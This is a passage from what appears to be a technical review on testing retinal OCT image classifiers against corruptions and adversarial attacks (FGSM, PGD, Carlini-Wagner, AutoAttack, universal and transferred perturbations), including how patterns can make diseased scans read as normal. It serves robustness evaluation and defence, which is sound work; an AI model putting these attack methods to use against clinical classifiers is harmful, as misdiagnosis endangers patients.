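The next measurement is accuracy on scans with ordinary defects. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) provides a standard set of artificial defects, or corruptions, for the 224 by 224 versions of the MedMNIST datasets. The corruptions for OCTMNIST are speckle noise, defocus blur, motion blur, reduced contrast, JPEG compression and pixelation, each at five levels of severity.

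Their main score uses balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. For each corruption, they add up a network's balanced errors over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. A second score first subtracts each network's clean error, so it measures only the error that the corruption adds. These ratios help rank networks, but someone deciding whether to use a classifier also needs its plain accuracy at each level.

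Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones. Averaged over all twelve datasets, the convolutional network VGG16 had the highest balanced accuracy on clean images, 80.5%, but dropped to 65.9% on corrupted images. A vision transformer dropped less, from 78.9% to 72.0%.

Training on corrupted images helps a network classify corrupted scans, partly because it has already seen the kind of damage used in the test. Di Salvo and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which shows how well a network's scores rank images with a given label above the rest, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A ResNet trained without extra corruptions scored 89.3 on corrupted OCTMNIST scans. Training on the full list of corruptions added 9.2 points, but the gain was 4.5 points when they tested only on families of corruption left out of training.

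Two classifiers with similar accuracy on clean scans can differ widely when the scans have a single defect. *RetiDual-Select* compares RETFound with MedSigLIP, a model pretrained on a broader range of medical images, each with one trained layer on top. The tests covered three levels each of blur, noise, reduced contrast, reduced brightness and JPEG compression. On clean scans from Kermany's set, RETFound scored 98.14% and MedSigLIP 96.38%. When contrast was cut to 40% of its original value, RETFound's accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points and MedSigLIP's by only 2 to 3. Stretching the grey levels back over a wider range almost restored RETFound's accuracy, so the low-contrast scans still contained most of the anatomical information. A clinic could try this correction in preprocessing, although the test used artificially degraded stored images, not poor scans from a real instrument.

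### Corruptions and attacks in one study

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested the same networks on clean, corrupted and attacked images. ZACH-ViT is a small vision transformer that does not encode the position of each image patch and averages over all the patches. The researchers compared it with three other small networks on seven MedMNIST datasets, including OCTMNIST. Every network had fewer than a million parameters, started from random weights, and trained for 23 passes over only 50 images per class, which came to 200 scans for OCTMNIST. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

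The corruptions were noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, and cutout, which blanks part of the image. Each had three levels. The attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD, both with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 (1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels).

The score was macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the scans given that label that really have it, and macro-F1 is the average over the labels. These are the OCTMNIST results, averaged over seeds and over all the levels or budgets:

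| Network | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 0.304 | 0.255 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| TransMIL | 0.258 | 0.226 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| ABMIL | 0.219 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Minimal-ViT | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

ZACH-ViT kept 84% of its clean score under corruptions and less than 4% under PGD. Its macro-F1 under PGD averaged 0.011 over four budgets. This average does not give the score at one grey level, but the four scores add up to about 0.044 and none can be negative, so macro-F1 was below 0.05 even at the smallest budget.

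However, the clean scores are very low. Random guessing among four equally common labels gives a macro-F1 of about 0.25, so ZACH-ViT was only slightly better than guessing and two of the networks were worse. *RA-OCTNET* (Senthilkumar, Jayasundar and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.847 for a network of 1.23 million parameters on the 64 by 64 version of OCTMNIST. The ZACH-ViT results therefore show little about how a good OCT classifier would perform under either kind of change.

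The share of its clean score that a model keeps is also misleading when the clean score is low. ABMIL kept 99% of its score under corruptions, but that score was already very low. A program that labelled every scan "normal" would have a macro-F1 of 0.10 on a balanced test set and would keep that score under any corruption or attack.

Corruption tests and PGD attacks ranked the networks differently. Across all seven datasets, ZACH-ViT had the best average rank under corruptions and ABMIL came third, but ABMIL came first under PGD. Corruptions are not chosen to do the most harm to the classification of a particular scan, so a good result on them cannot replace testing with an attack.

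## Attacking the classifier through its gradients

The owner of a classifier has its weights and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of a scan. FGSM uses this gradient once, while later attacks use it many times and more carefully. Any of these attacks can miss an image that would fool the classifier, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

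### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. For a scan x with correct label y, the altered scan is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient, with one number for each pixel. The tester runs the scan through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. The sign function discards the size of each number and keeps +1 if raising the pixel raises the loss, −1 if lowering it does, and 0 if neither has any effect. Each pixel then moves by ε in the direction of its sign, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest limit. Epsilon is the only setting.

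A classifier with four pixels is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it multiplies the pixels (0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.30) by the weights (2, −3, 1, −2), adds a bias of 0.3, and reports disease if the score is above zero:

1.00 − 1.20 + 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.10.

The patient has the disease, so the loss rises as the score falls. Lowering the first and third pixels and raising the second and fourth reduces the score, so the signs are (−, +, −, +). If every pixel moves by ε, the score falls by (2 + 3 + 1 + 2)ε = 8ε. The label flips once ε exceeds 0.1/8 = 0.0125, or 3.2 grey levels. If pixels can change only by whole grey levels, a change of three levels (0.0118) leaves the score at about 0.006, so flipping the label takes four (0.0157).

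With an epsilon of 0.02 (5.1 grey levels), the pixels become (0.48, 0.42, 0.58, 0.32) and the score is −0.06. Of the 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by this amount, only two flip the label.

The 8 in this example is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If an image has n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by εmn, so the same epsilon moves the score more in a larger image. For logistic regression, which converts a score like this one into a probability, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss further. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at an epsilon of 0.25 (64 grey levels).

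Deep networks respond less evenly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the slope changes in a network's response between a clean image and an altered one, and found many more along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The gradient at the clean scan can therefore be a poor predictor of the network's response a few grey levels away. If the loss peaks when a pixel has changed by one level (0.0039) and then falls, FGSM with a budget of four levels (0.0157) overshoots the peak.

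### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, divided the single step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method starts at the clean scan, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Clip returns every pixel to within ε of its clean value and to the valid range. The method computes a new gradient after each step, so the direction of a pixel's change can reverse. Suppose a pixel starts at level 120 with a budget of two levels (ε = 0.0078). Two upward steps of one level each take it to 122. If the gradient still points up, the next step takes it to 123 and clipping returns it to 122. If the gradient has reversed, the next step takes it to 121.

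Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in grey levels. A budget of 8 levels (0.031) gets ten steps, which take about ten times as much computation as FGSM.

They compared the two methods on 50,000 everyday photographs. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy stayed roughly constant up to 32 grey levels (0.125) before falling almost to zero at 128 (0.50). The iterative method did more damage at budgets below 48 levels (0.19). Above that, its effect stopped growing and FGSM did more damage, because a single step of that size destroys the image's content. Few OCT tests use budgets that large, but the crossover matters when interpreting a curve that includes them.

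To push the classifier toward a chosen label, such as "normal" on a CNV scan, the tester computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD adds a random starting point to the basic iterative method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first move every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, then take the same small steps. "Projection" is the general name for bringing the perturbation back within the allowed budget, and under an L-infinity budget it is the same as clipping. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes an open-source testing library, treats the basic iterative method as PGD without the random start.

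A random start lets the tester run the attack several times on one scan and reach different parts of the budget. The scan counts as correctly labelled only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of extra steps and runs on a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits, using an epsilon of 0.3 (76.5 grey levels).

| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
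| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Testing with FGSM alone would have given an error rate of 4.4%, less than half the 10.7% under the longest attack. The gap was wider on small colour photographs, with a budget of 8 grey levels (0.031). A second adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

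Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The final losses were close together, and they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. But a small rise in the loss can change the predicted label of an image near the boundary between two labels. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a network's measured accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. That test covered only 1,000 images, so sampling error of about three points either way could explain part of the difference.

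Step size causes more trouble than either of the other settings. With steps of 0.1 grey levels, ten steps move a pixel by at most one level, so the attack cannot use the full budget of two levels (0.0078). With steps larger than the budget, pixels tend to jump from one edge of the allowed range to the other. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) warn that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to step size, and they draw it at random to reduce this sensitivity. As a rule of thumb, the number of steps times the step size should be at least twice the budget (2ε), because a pixel that starts at one edge may need to reach the other.

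In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε, a total of 5ε, with three random starts. The loss levelled off before the last step, which is a good sign that the attack had enough steps. With a budget of two grey levels, each step is half a level, so the program has to keep fractional grey levels during the attack and round only at the end.

Durgule also recorded the attack step at which small networks trained on pictures of clothing first misclassified each image. Networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves during the attack but differed more clearly in the number of steps to failure. A tester can record this number with almost no extra work, as long as the count excludes scans that were misclassified before the attack.

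### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attacks so far fix a budget and raise the loss as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. The L2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z stands for the network's raw scores, before the standard formula turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose the raw scores for a scan are 6 for CNV, 3 for normal, 2 for DME and 1 for drusen, and the target is normal. Then f is 6 − 3 = 3, and it falls to zero when the normal score equals the CNV score. The setting κ (kappa) can require a larger margin. With κ = 5, the search continues until the normal score exceeds every other score by 5.

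The constant c balances the two aims. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image and the label stays correct, but if c is too large, the label changes with a bigger perturbation than necessary. The program finds a suitable c by testing values and halving the range after each trial. It writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w, and searches over w.

An L-infinity version needs a further adjustment because the L-infinity distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most. Its gradient does nothing to shrink the other changes, so the search swings back and forth between pixels. Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes fall below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and continue.

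In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tried to make a network for everyday photographs give randomly chosen labels. Their L-infinity attack always succeeded, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.006 (1.5 grey levels). An iterative gradient-sign attack succeeded on 99% of attempts, with an average of 0.01 (2.6 levels), and FGSM succeeded on only 2%. The new attack was about ten times slower than the iterative one.

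Its use of raw scores matters most for very confident networks. If the raw score for CNV is 200 above the others, the other labels' final scores are about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then also rounds to zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the clean scan unchanged, and the classifier appears to have resisted the attack.

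Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened scores of a first, had this effect. Carlini and Wagner found that it raised the typical total size of the raw scores from 5.8 to 482. Older attacks failed on the distilled networks because the networks' gradients had vanished. Attacks on the raw scores succeeded, and dividing the raw scores by 100 before computing the loss also restored the gradient.

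### AutoAttack

The results of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack depend on settings that a tester can choose badly. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) calls AutoAttack the gold standard and uses it to compare five networks on photographs of skin.

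The first part, APGD-CE, is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a step size that adjusts during the run. The second, APGD-DLR, uses the same search, but its loss is the gap between the raw scores of the correct label and a target label, divided by the spread among the highest scores. Multiplying every raw score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflating the scores does not make the gradient vanish.

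The third part, FAB, searches for the nearest point at which the label changes, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, but has no constant c to tune. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), each step takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. The last part, Square Attack, changes square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where misleading gradients make the other three fail.

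AutoAttack counts an image as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each leave 60% of scans correctly labelled but succeed on different scans, accuracy against both can be as low as 20%.

The standard settings target nine wrong labels and allow Square Attack 5,000 queries. A classifier with Kermany's four labels has only three wrong labels for any scan, so the tester has to reduce the number of targets. The targeted ratio loss needs at least four labels, so it can't be used on the binary classifiers common in early ophthalmology studies. For those, PGD on the difference between the two raw scores is a simple substitute.

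### Plotting robust accuracy against epsilon

Testing at a single budget gives only one point on the accuracy curve, so the tester attacks the same scans at a series of budgets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grey levels (0.0039 to 0.50), and plots the share still labelled correctly at each. Clean accuracy is the point at zero, and each attack gets its own line. The Carlini-Wagner attack can produce a curve from one set of runs. The tester records the smallest change that produced any wrong label for each scan, then counts, for each budget ε, the scans for which that change is larger than ε.

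The budgets above 16 levels (0.063) are for checking the attack, since a doctor would easily see changes that large. With a budget of 128 levels, an attacker can turn every scan into the same plain grey square. The classifier must give all these squares the same label, which is correct for only 25% of a test set with four equally common labels. Any attack that leaves more than 25% correct at this budget has failed to find misclassified images that certainly exist. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7 (178.5 grey levels).

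The true curve cannot rise, because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does. At small and moderate budgets, an attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step. The following invented figures compare a sound test of an ordinary classifier with a suspect test.

| Budget in grey levels (0 to 1 scale) | Sound test, FGSM | Sound test, PGD | Suspect test, FGSM | Suspect test, PGD |
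|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 (0.0039) | 55% | 20% | 74% | 89% |
| 2 (0.0078) | 40% | 3% | 61% | 87% |
| 8 (0.031) | 33% | 0% | 48% | 84% |
| 32 (0.125) | 30% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 128 (0.50) | 20% | 0% | 33% | 78% |

In the sound test, accuracy under FGSM levels off in the middle of the range, much as it did for Kurakin and colleagues, while accuracy under PGD falls quickly to zero. In the suspect test, PGD lowers accuracy less than FGSM does at every budget, and still leaves it at 78% at a budget where the true accuracy under attack cannot exceed 25%. The tester can learn almost nothing about the classifier from that PGD line and has to repair the attack before reporting a result.

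An adversarially trained network loses accuracy more slowly at first as the perturbation grows. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network held up well as far as 0.3 (76.5 grey levels), the budget used in its training, and then dropped sharply, which a test at only that budget would have missed.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients point the attack in the wrong direction or give it no direction, so the network looks robust even though images that fool it exist within the perturbation budget. Causes include vanishing gradients in distilled networks and steps that cannot pass a gradient backwards, such as rounding during preprocessing.

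Besides checking for the two signs in the table above, the tester can run a longer attack. If accuracy is still falling between 100 and 1,000 steps, the shorter attack was too weak. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that accuracy drops only marginally between those two lengths and changes little with restarts, and takes this as evidence against gradient masking. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a longer attack also changes nothing when the gradient is zero. Attacks on the raw scores and attacks that don't use gradients can test for that case.

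The same study addresses a problem specific to classifiers that add random noise to their own calculations. Such a classifier will eventually get even a clean image wrong if the tester submits it often enough, so a long series of attacks can make the classifier look worse than it is. To avoid this, the study used the same noise throughout the series.

In their 2026 GreenShield comparison, Qasaimeh and colleagues trained several small transformers on clean OCT-C8 scans mixed with adversarial samples from PGD and the basic iterative method. One of them, ViT-Small, resisted both attacks but did poorly under FGSM and under a hybrid attack that takes one FGSM step to the edge of the perturbation budget, then continues with PGD.

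At the same budget, a thorough PGD search should do at least as much harm as FGSM, because every FGSM sample lies within the region PGD searches. PGD evidently missed the more harmful FGSM samples here, so its figure overstates ViT-Small's robustness. The hybrid attack's success supports this, since PGD steps worked from a different starting point.

Qasaimeh and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting: the network had learned to withstand the particular samples it saw in training. Gradient masking is also possible. The two can occur together if training bends the loss around the clean scan so that small steps fail to find a damaging perturbation. Longer PGD runs with many random starts, some starting from the FGSM sample, and an attack on the raw scores would help distinguish the two. In either case, the network's robust accuracy is no higher than its accuracy under the most damaging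 attack.

They argue that their own model does not mask its gradients, because the loss rose and accuracy fell as the budget grew from 2 to 16 grey levels (0.0078 to 0.063). They also ran PGD with three random restarts. These checks are sensible, but a network with partly masked gradients can pass the first, and even the largest budget is well below the range where accuracy has to collapse. They leave AutoAttack for future work and list it among L2 attacks, although it also has an L-infinity version.

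A network can also overfit to the attack it is trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM samples with a large epsilon learned to recognise those samples but had no robustness to PGD. Such a network would pass a test that used only FGSM.

### A claim of resistance based on four scans

Bhandari, Shahi and Neupane (2023), in *Evaluating Retinal Disease Diagnosis with an Interpretable Lightweight CNN Model*, describe their OCT classifier as resistant to adversarial attacks, though they trained it without any defence against them. The model has five convolutional layers and 983,716 weights. It sorts scans of 180 by 180 pixels into Kermany's four classes, and its accuracy on clean test scans averaged 94.29%.

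The only attack was FGSM. Bhandari and colleagues show one scan for each label at an epsilon of 0.1 (25.5 grey levels):

| Correct label | Label after FGSM |
|---|---|
| Drusen | Drusen |
| Normal | Drusen |
| CNV | CNV |
| DME | CNV |

Two of the four labels are wrong. Bhandari and colleagues add that all four categories remained stable below 0.1, and in their abstract they generalize this to say that the model correctly handles every noise level below 0.1. They do not report accuracy under attack at any perturbation budget, and they did not run PGD.

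Four scans cannot support such a claim. With two correct out of four, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 7% to 93%. Even if all four had kept their labels at some smaller budget, the true accuracy there could be as low as 40%. The attack was also a poor choice, because a single large step can overshoot the harmful region and leave the label correct. An undefended network that withstood changes of up to 25 grey levels would be very unusual among the networks described so far. It is much more likely that the test was too weak to find the failures. Running PGD on a few hundred scans at one or two grey levels (0.0039 or 0.0078) would settle the question.

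### A minimum set of tests and its cost

The set below suits a classifier with four labels. The main budget is the one specified in the threat model, for example two grey levels (0.0078). Compute is measured in forward passes, each of which labels one scan. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so each gradient step counts as three.

| Test | Settings | Maximum forward passes per scan |
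|---|---|---|
| Clean scans and random noise | Noise at eight budgets | 9 |
| FGSM | Eight budgets, all from the same gradient | 11 |
| PGD for the curve | Eight budgets, 20 steps of ε/4, one random start | 480 |
| Long PGD on the cross-entropy loss | Main budget, 100 steps of ε/10, five random starts | 1,500 |
| Long PGD on the gap between raw scores | The same settings | 1,500 |
| Long PGD towards "normal" | The same settings, CNV and DME scans only | 1,500 |
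| AutoAttack | Main budget, three wrong labels, 100 steps for each gradient attack, 5,000 queries | 7,400 |

For 1,000 test scans, half of them CNV or DME, the total is at most about 11.7 million forward passes. A graphics card that labels 1,000 scans a second would finish in a little over three hours, and a card a quarter as fast would take about 13 hours. Testing an undefended classifier takes much less time, because the program can drop a scan from an attack as soon as its label changes. Square Attack accounts for nearly half the total, so a tester short of time can run it last, and only on the scans whose labels the other attacks failed to change.

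The Carlini-Wagner attack is too slow to run on every scan. Trying 20 values of c with 1,000 steps each takes about 60,000 forward passes for one scan and one target label. A random sample of 100 scans takes 100 minutes per target label on the faster card. If Carlini-Wagner finds harmful images within the main budget for scans that all the other attacks failed to break, those attacks need better settings.

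When reloading the saved scans to count errors, the tester should also confirm that no pixel has moved by more than the budget. Running the whole set on an undefended copy of the classifier first also helps. If PGD cannot bring that copy's accuracy close to zero at 8 grey levels (0.031), the most likely cause is an error in the test code.

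## Attacks that work without access to the model or the individual scan

Gradient attacks need the classifier's weights and a new calculation for every scan, but other attacks can omit one or both. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's labels for most scans it is added to. An attacker without the weights can design a perturbation using the classifier's scores or a substitute network.

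### How one pattern can change most labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a single pattern that stays within a budget and changes the label of most images it is added to. The search starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the program moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest further change that would do so, adds this to the pattern and brings the result back within the budget. It goes through the set again until the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, reaches a chosen target.

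Patterns limited to 10 grey levels per pixel (0.039) and computed from 10,000 everyday photographs changed 78% to 94% of the labels on new photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs changed one network's labels on more than 30% of new photographs.

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how one pattern can work on many scans. Its score is a weighted sum, so the FGSM pattern is the same for every scan and lowers every score by the same amount, unless a pixel reaches black or white. Adding the pattern therefore changes many "disease" labels to "healthy" and leaves the "healthy" labels unchanged.

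In a deep network, the gradient differs from scan to scan, but not randomly. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found directions, shared by many images, along which the boundary between labels curves in the same way. They proved that small universal perturbations exist under this condition. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that when a network receives an image plus a universal pattern, the pattern influences the prediction more than the image does. This fits networks' tendency to assign altered images to only one or two labels.

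### Universal perturbations on OCT scans

The main OCT experiment is by Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. They drew 7,840 training scans and 3,360 test scans from version 3 of Kermany's set, divided equally among the four labels. They describe the draw as random and without duplicates, but not as split by patient, so their clean accuracies may be too high. They retrained all the layers of seven convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on scans of 299 by 299 pixels. Clean accuracy averaged 95.8%.

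They built the patterns from the training scans using FGSM steps and measured success on the test scans. They set the size of each pattern to 6% of the average size of a scan. Under the L-infinity norm, this allows any pixel to change by up to about 15 grey levels (0.06). Under the L2 norm, it gives a root-mean-square change of about 3 levels (0.012), although single pixels can change by more.

| Network | Labels changed, L-infinity pattern | Labels changed, random pattern of equal size | Labelled CNV, L2 pattern aimed at CNV | Labelled normal, L2 pattern aimed at normal |
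|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 73.9% | 3.4% | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| VGG16 | 74.9% | 1.8% | 97.7% | 32.4% |
| VGG19 | 74.7% | 2.1% | 97.5% | 41.2% |
| ResNet50 | 74.8% | 5.4% | 98.5% | 84.9% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 74.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 84.5% |
| DenseNet 121 | 73.0% | 3.6% | 88.1% | 41.8% |
| DenseNet 169 | 72.3% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 41.7% |

A pattern that gives every scan in a balanced four-label test set the same label changes only three quarters of the labels, because the other quarter of the scans had that label already. A fooling rate near 75% therefore means the classifier has failed almost completely. The untargeted L2 patterns changed between 50.3% and 72.8% of the labels. The L2 pattern for Inception V3 made it label 90% of DME scans, 96% of drusen scans and 94% of normal scans as CNV, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to about 30%.

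The two targeted columns also include scans that belong to the target class, so a pattern with no effect would score about 25%. Patterns aimed at CNV worked on every network, while those aimed at "normal" worked well on three and poorly on the other four. Misclassifying diseased scans as normal is more dangerous because it can cancel an urgent referral. The pattern aimed at "normal" made Inception V3 classify 69% of CNV scans and 80% of DME scans as normal.

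Hirano and colleagues describe the patterns as almost imperceptible and show examples, but they did not test whether doctors notice them. A change of 15 levels is far larger than the one or two levels that can be enough when the attacker computes a new perturbation for each scan.

They then retrained Inception V3 on universal perturbations made to fool it. In each of five rounds, they computed ten L2 patterns, added one at random to each scan in half of the training set, trained for five more passes and attacked the result with a new pattern. The fooling rate fell from 70.2% to 13.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The improvement was uneven, since the network still labelled 40% of normal scans as DME. The success rate of patterns aimed at CNV fell from about 95% to the 25% baseline.

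The defence worked much less well on skin photographs, where the fooling rate fell only from 92.2% to 82.1%. The OCT results cover only one network and universal patterns. A network that withstands one pattern shared by all scans could still fail when PGD computes a separate perturbation for each scan.

### Patterns made without patient scans or without the weights

Hospitals keep most of their scans private, but an attacker can compute a pattern from other images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used 100,000 everyday photographs converted to grey, though the attacker still had the classifier's weights. With changes limited to about 20 grey levels (0.08), patterns from ImageNet photographs changed about 60% of the labels on Inception V3, and patterns from Open Images, another public collection, changed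 about 40%. On ResNet50 and VGG16, the figure was 60% to 70%.

Patterns aimed at "normal" were even more effective, producing that label for between 92.3% and 99.8% of scans across three networks and both photograph collections. Patterns aimed at CNV worked on at least 96% of scans with Inception V3 and VGG16, but on only 35.5% and 48.3% with ResNet50.

Minagi and colleagues suspected that the weakness came from pretraining on photographs, because retraining on scans leaves much of the original network in place. To test this, they trained an Inception V3 on OCT scans from random weights. Its clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 95.3%, but an ImageNet pattern still changed 75.3% of its labels, about as many as a pattern computed from the OCT training scans (74.5%). This test allowed patterns of about 40 grey levels (0.16) instead of 20, and a random pattern of that size changed 9.9% of labels.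 Pretraining therefore cannot fully explain the weakness in OCT classifiers, though the test does not show what would happen at 20 levels.

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, attacked classifiers using only their output scores, without access to their weights. Their program starts with a blank pattern, picks a smooth wave pattern at random, and tries adding it and then subtracting it. If either version lowers a set of scans' total score for their original labels, the program keeps the change. It repeats this up to 5,000 times.

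They used 800 OCT scans for the search and measured success on the remaining 2,560 test scans. The perturbation budget was again about 20 grey levels (0.08).

| Network | Labels changed | Labels changed, random pattern | Labelled CNV, pattern aimed at CNV | Labelled normal, pattern aimed at normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 44.9% | 3.3% | 92.2% | 27.3% |
| ResNet50 | 69.3% | 4.3% | 93.5% | 28.6% |
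| VGG16 | 75.1% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 25.1% |

The attack could create false CNV diagnoses but could not hide disease, since the patterns aimed at "normal" did no better than random ones. Minagi and colleagues did hide disease with the same perturbation size when they had access to the model's weights, so the failure probably reflects the limits of this search rather than robustness in the networks.

The search is also slow. Each of its 5,000 steps can take two trials on all 800 scans, for a total of 8 million queries, or about three months at one query a second. Koga and Takemoto argue that this matters little because the attacker can reuse the finished pattern on any scan. But a clinic that limits and logs queries has a good chance of noticing the search before it finishes. Returning only the label, without the scores, would stop this particular search, but other attacks, such as HopSkipJump,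 need only labels to perturb a single image.

### Attacks transferred from a substitute network

Images made with FGSM or PGD on a substitute network often fool the target too, because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between labels.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much shared pretraining helps such attacks. They trained Inception V3 and DenseNet 121 networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs, starting from either ImageNet or random weights. The perturbation limit was 0.01 (2.6 grey levels). On clean images, the AUC (where 50 is chance) was 94 for the pretrained networks and 86 for those trained from random weights.

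| Target's starting weights | Substitute's starting weights | AUC under attack, same design | AUC under attack, different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0 | 24 |
| Random | Random | 44 | 55 |
| Random | ImageNet | 63 | 71 |
| ImageNet | Random | 80 | 86 |

An AUC of 0 means the target gave practically every healthy eye a higher disease score than every diseased one. The attacker did this without seeing the target's weights, by starting from the same public pretrained weights. When only the target was pretrained, the attack did much less harm.

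Shared pretraining also made attacks transfer better on chest X-rays, but in the main experiment it made them transfer worse on microscope images of lymph nodes. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that transfer increased most where pretraining had most improved performance on clean images, and suggested that the networks in those cases retain more of what they learned from ImageNet.

Different training data also weakened the attack. With random starting weights and the same design, the target's AUC was 44 when the substitute was trained on the same images, 56 when it was trained on an equal number of images from other patients, and 75 when it had half as many. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) notes that most published transfer tests assume the attacker knows the training data and the list of labels, so they may overstate what an outsider can do. The assumption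 is realistic, though, for a classifier trained on Kermany's public scans.

Searches found no comparable test on OCT scans with a separate perturbation for each image. Universal patterns hardly transferred in the OCT experiment by Hirano and colleagues. L2 patterns made on Inception V3 changed only about 2% of labels on the other network designs. On everyday photographs, patterns made on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every other network tested. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because OCT scans are grey and have few possible labels.

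The number of labels is unlikely to be the main reason. *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Mukherjee, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) used fundus photographs with only five labels, and its patterns did transfer between models. It measured agreement with the doctors' grades by quadratic kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A DenseNet 121 scored 0.85 on clean images, 0.27 with a pattern made using that same model, and 0.15 with one made using EfficientNet-B4.

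*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that transferred attacks succeed about 80% of the time or more, but this is not evidence about OCT. The paper lists RetinaMNIST as an OCT dataset, when it consists of colour fundus photographs. The networks also had their original ImageNet weights and no training on medical images, so they could not diagnose even unaltered images.

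### Retinal foundation models

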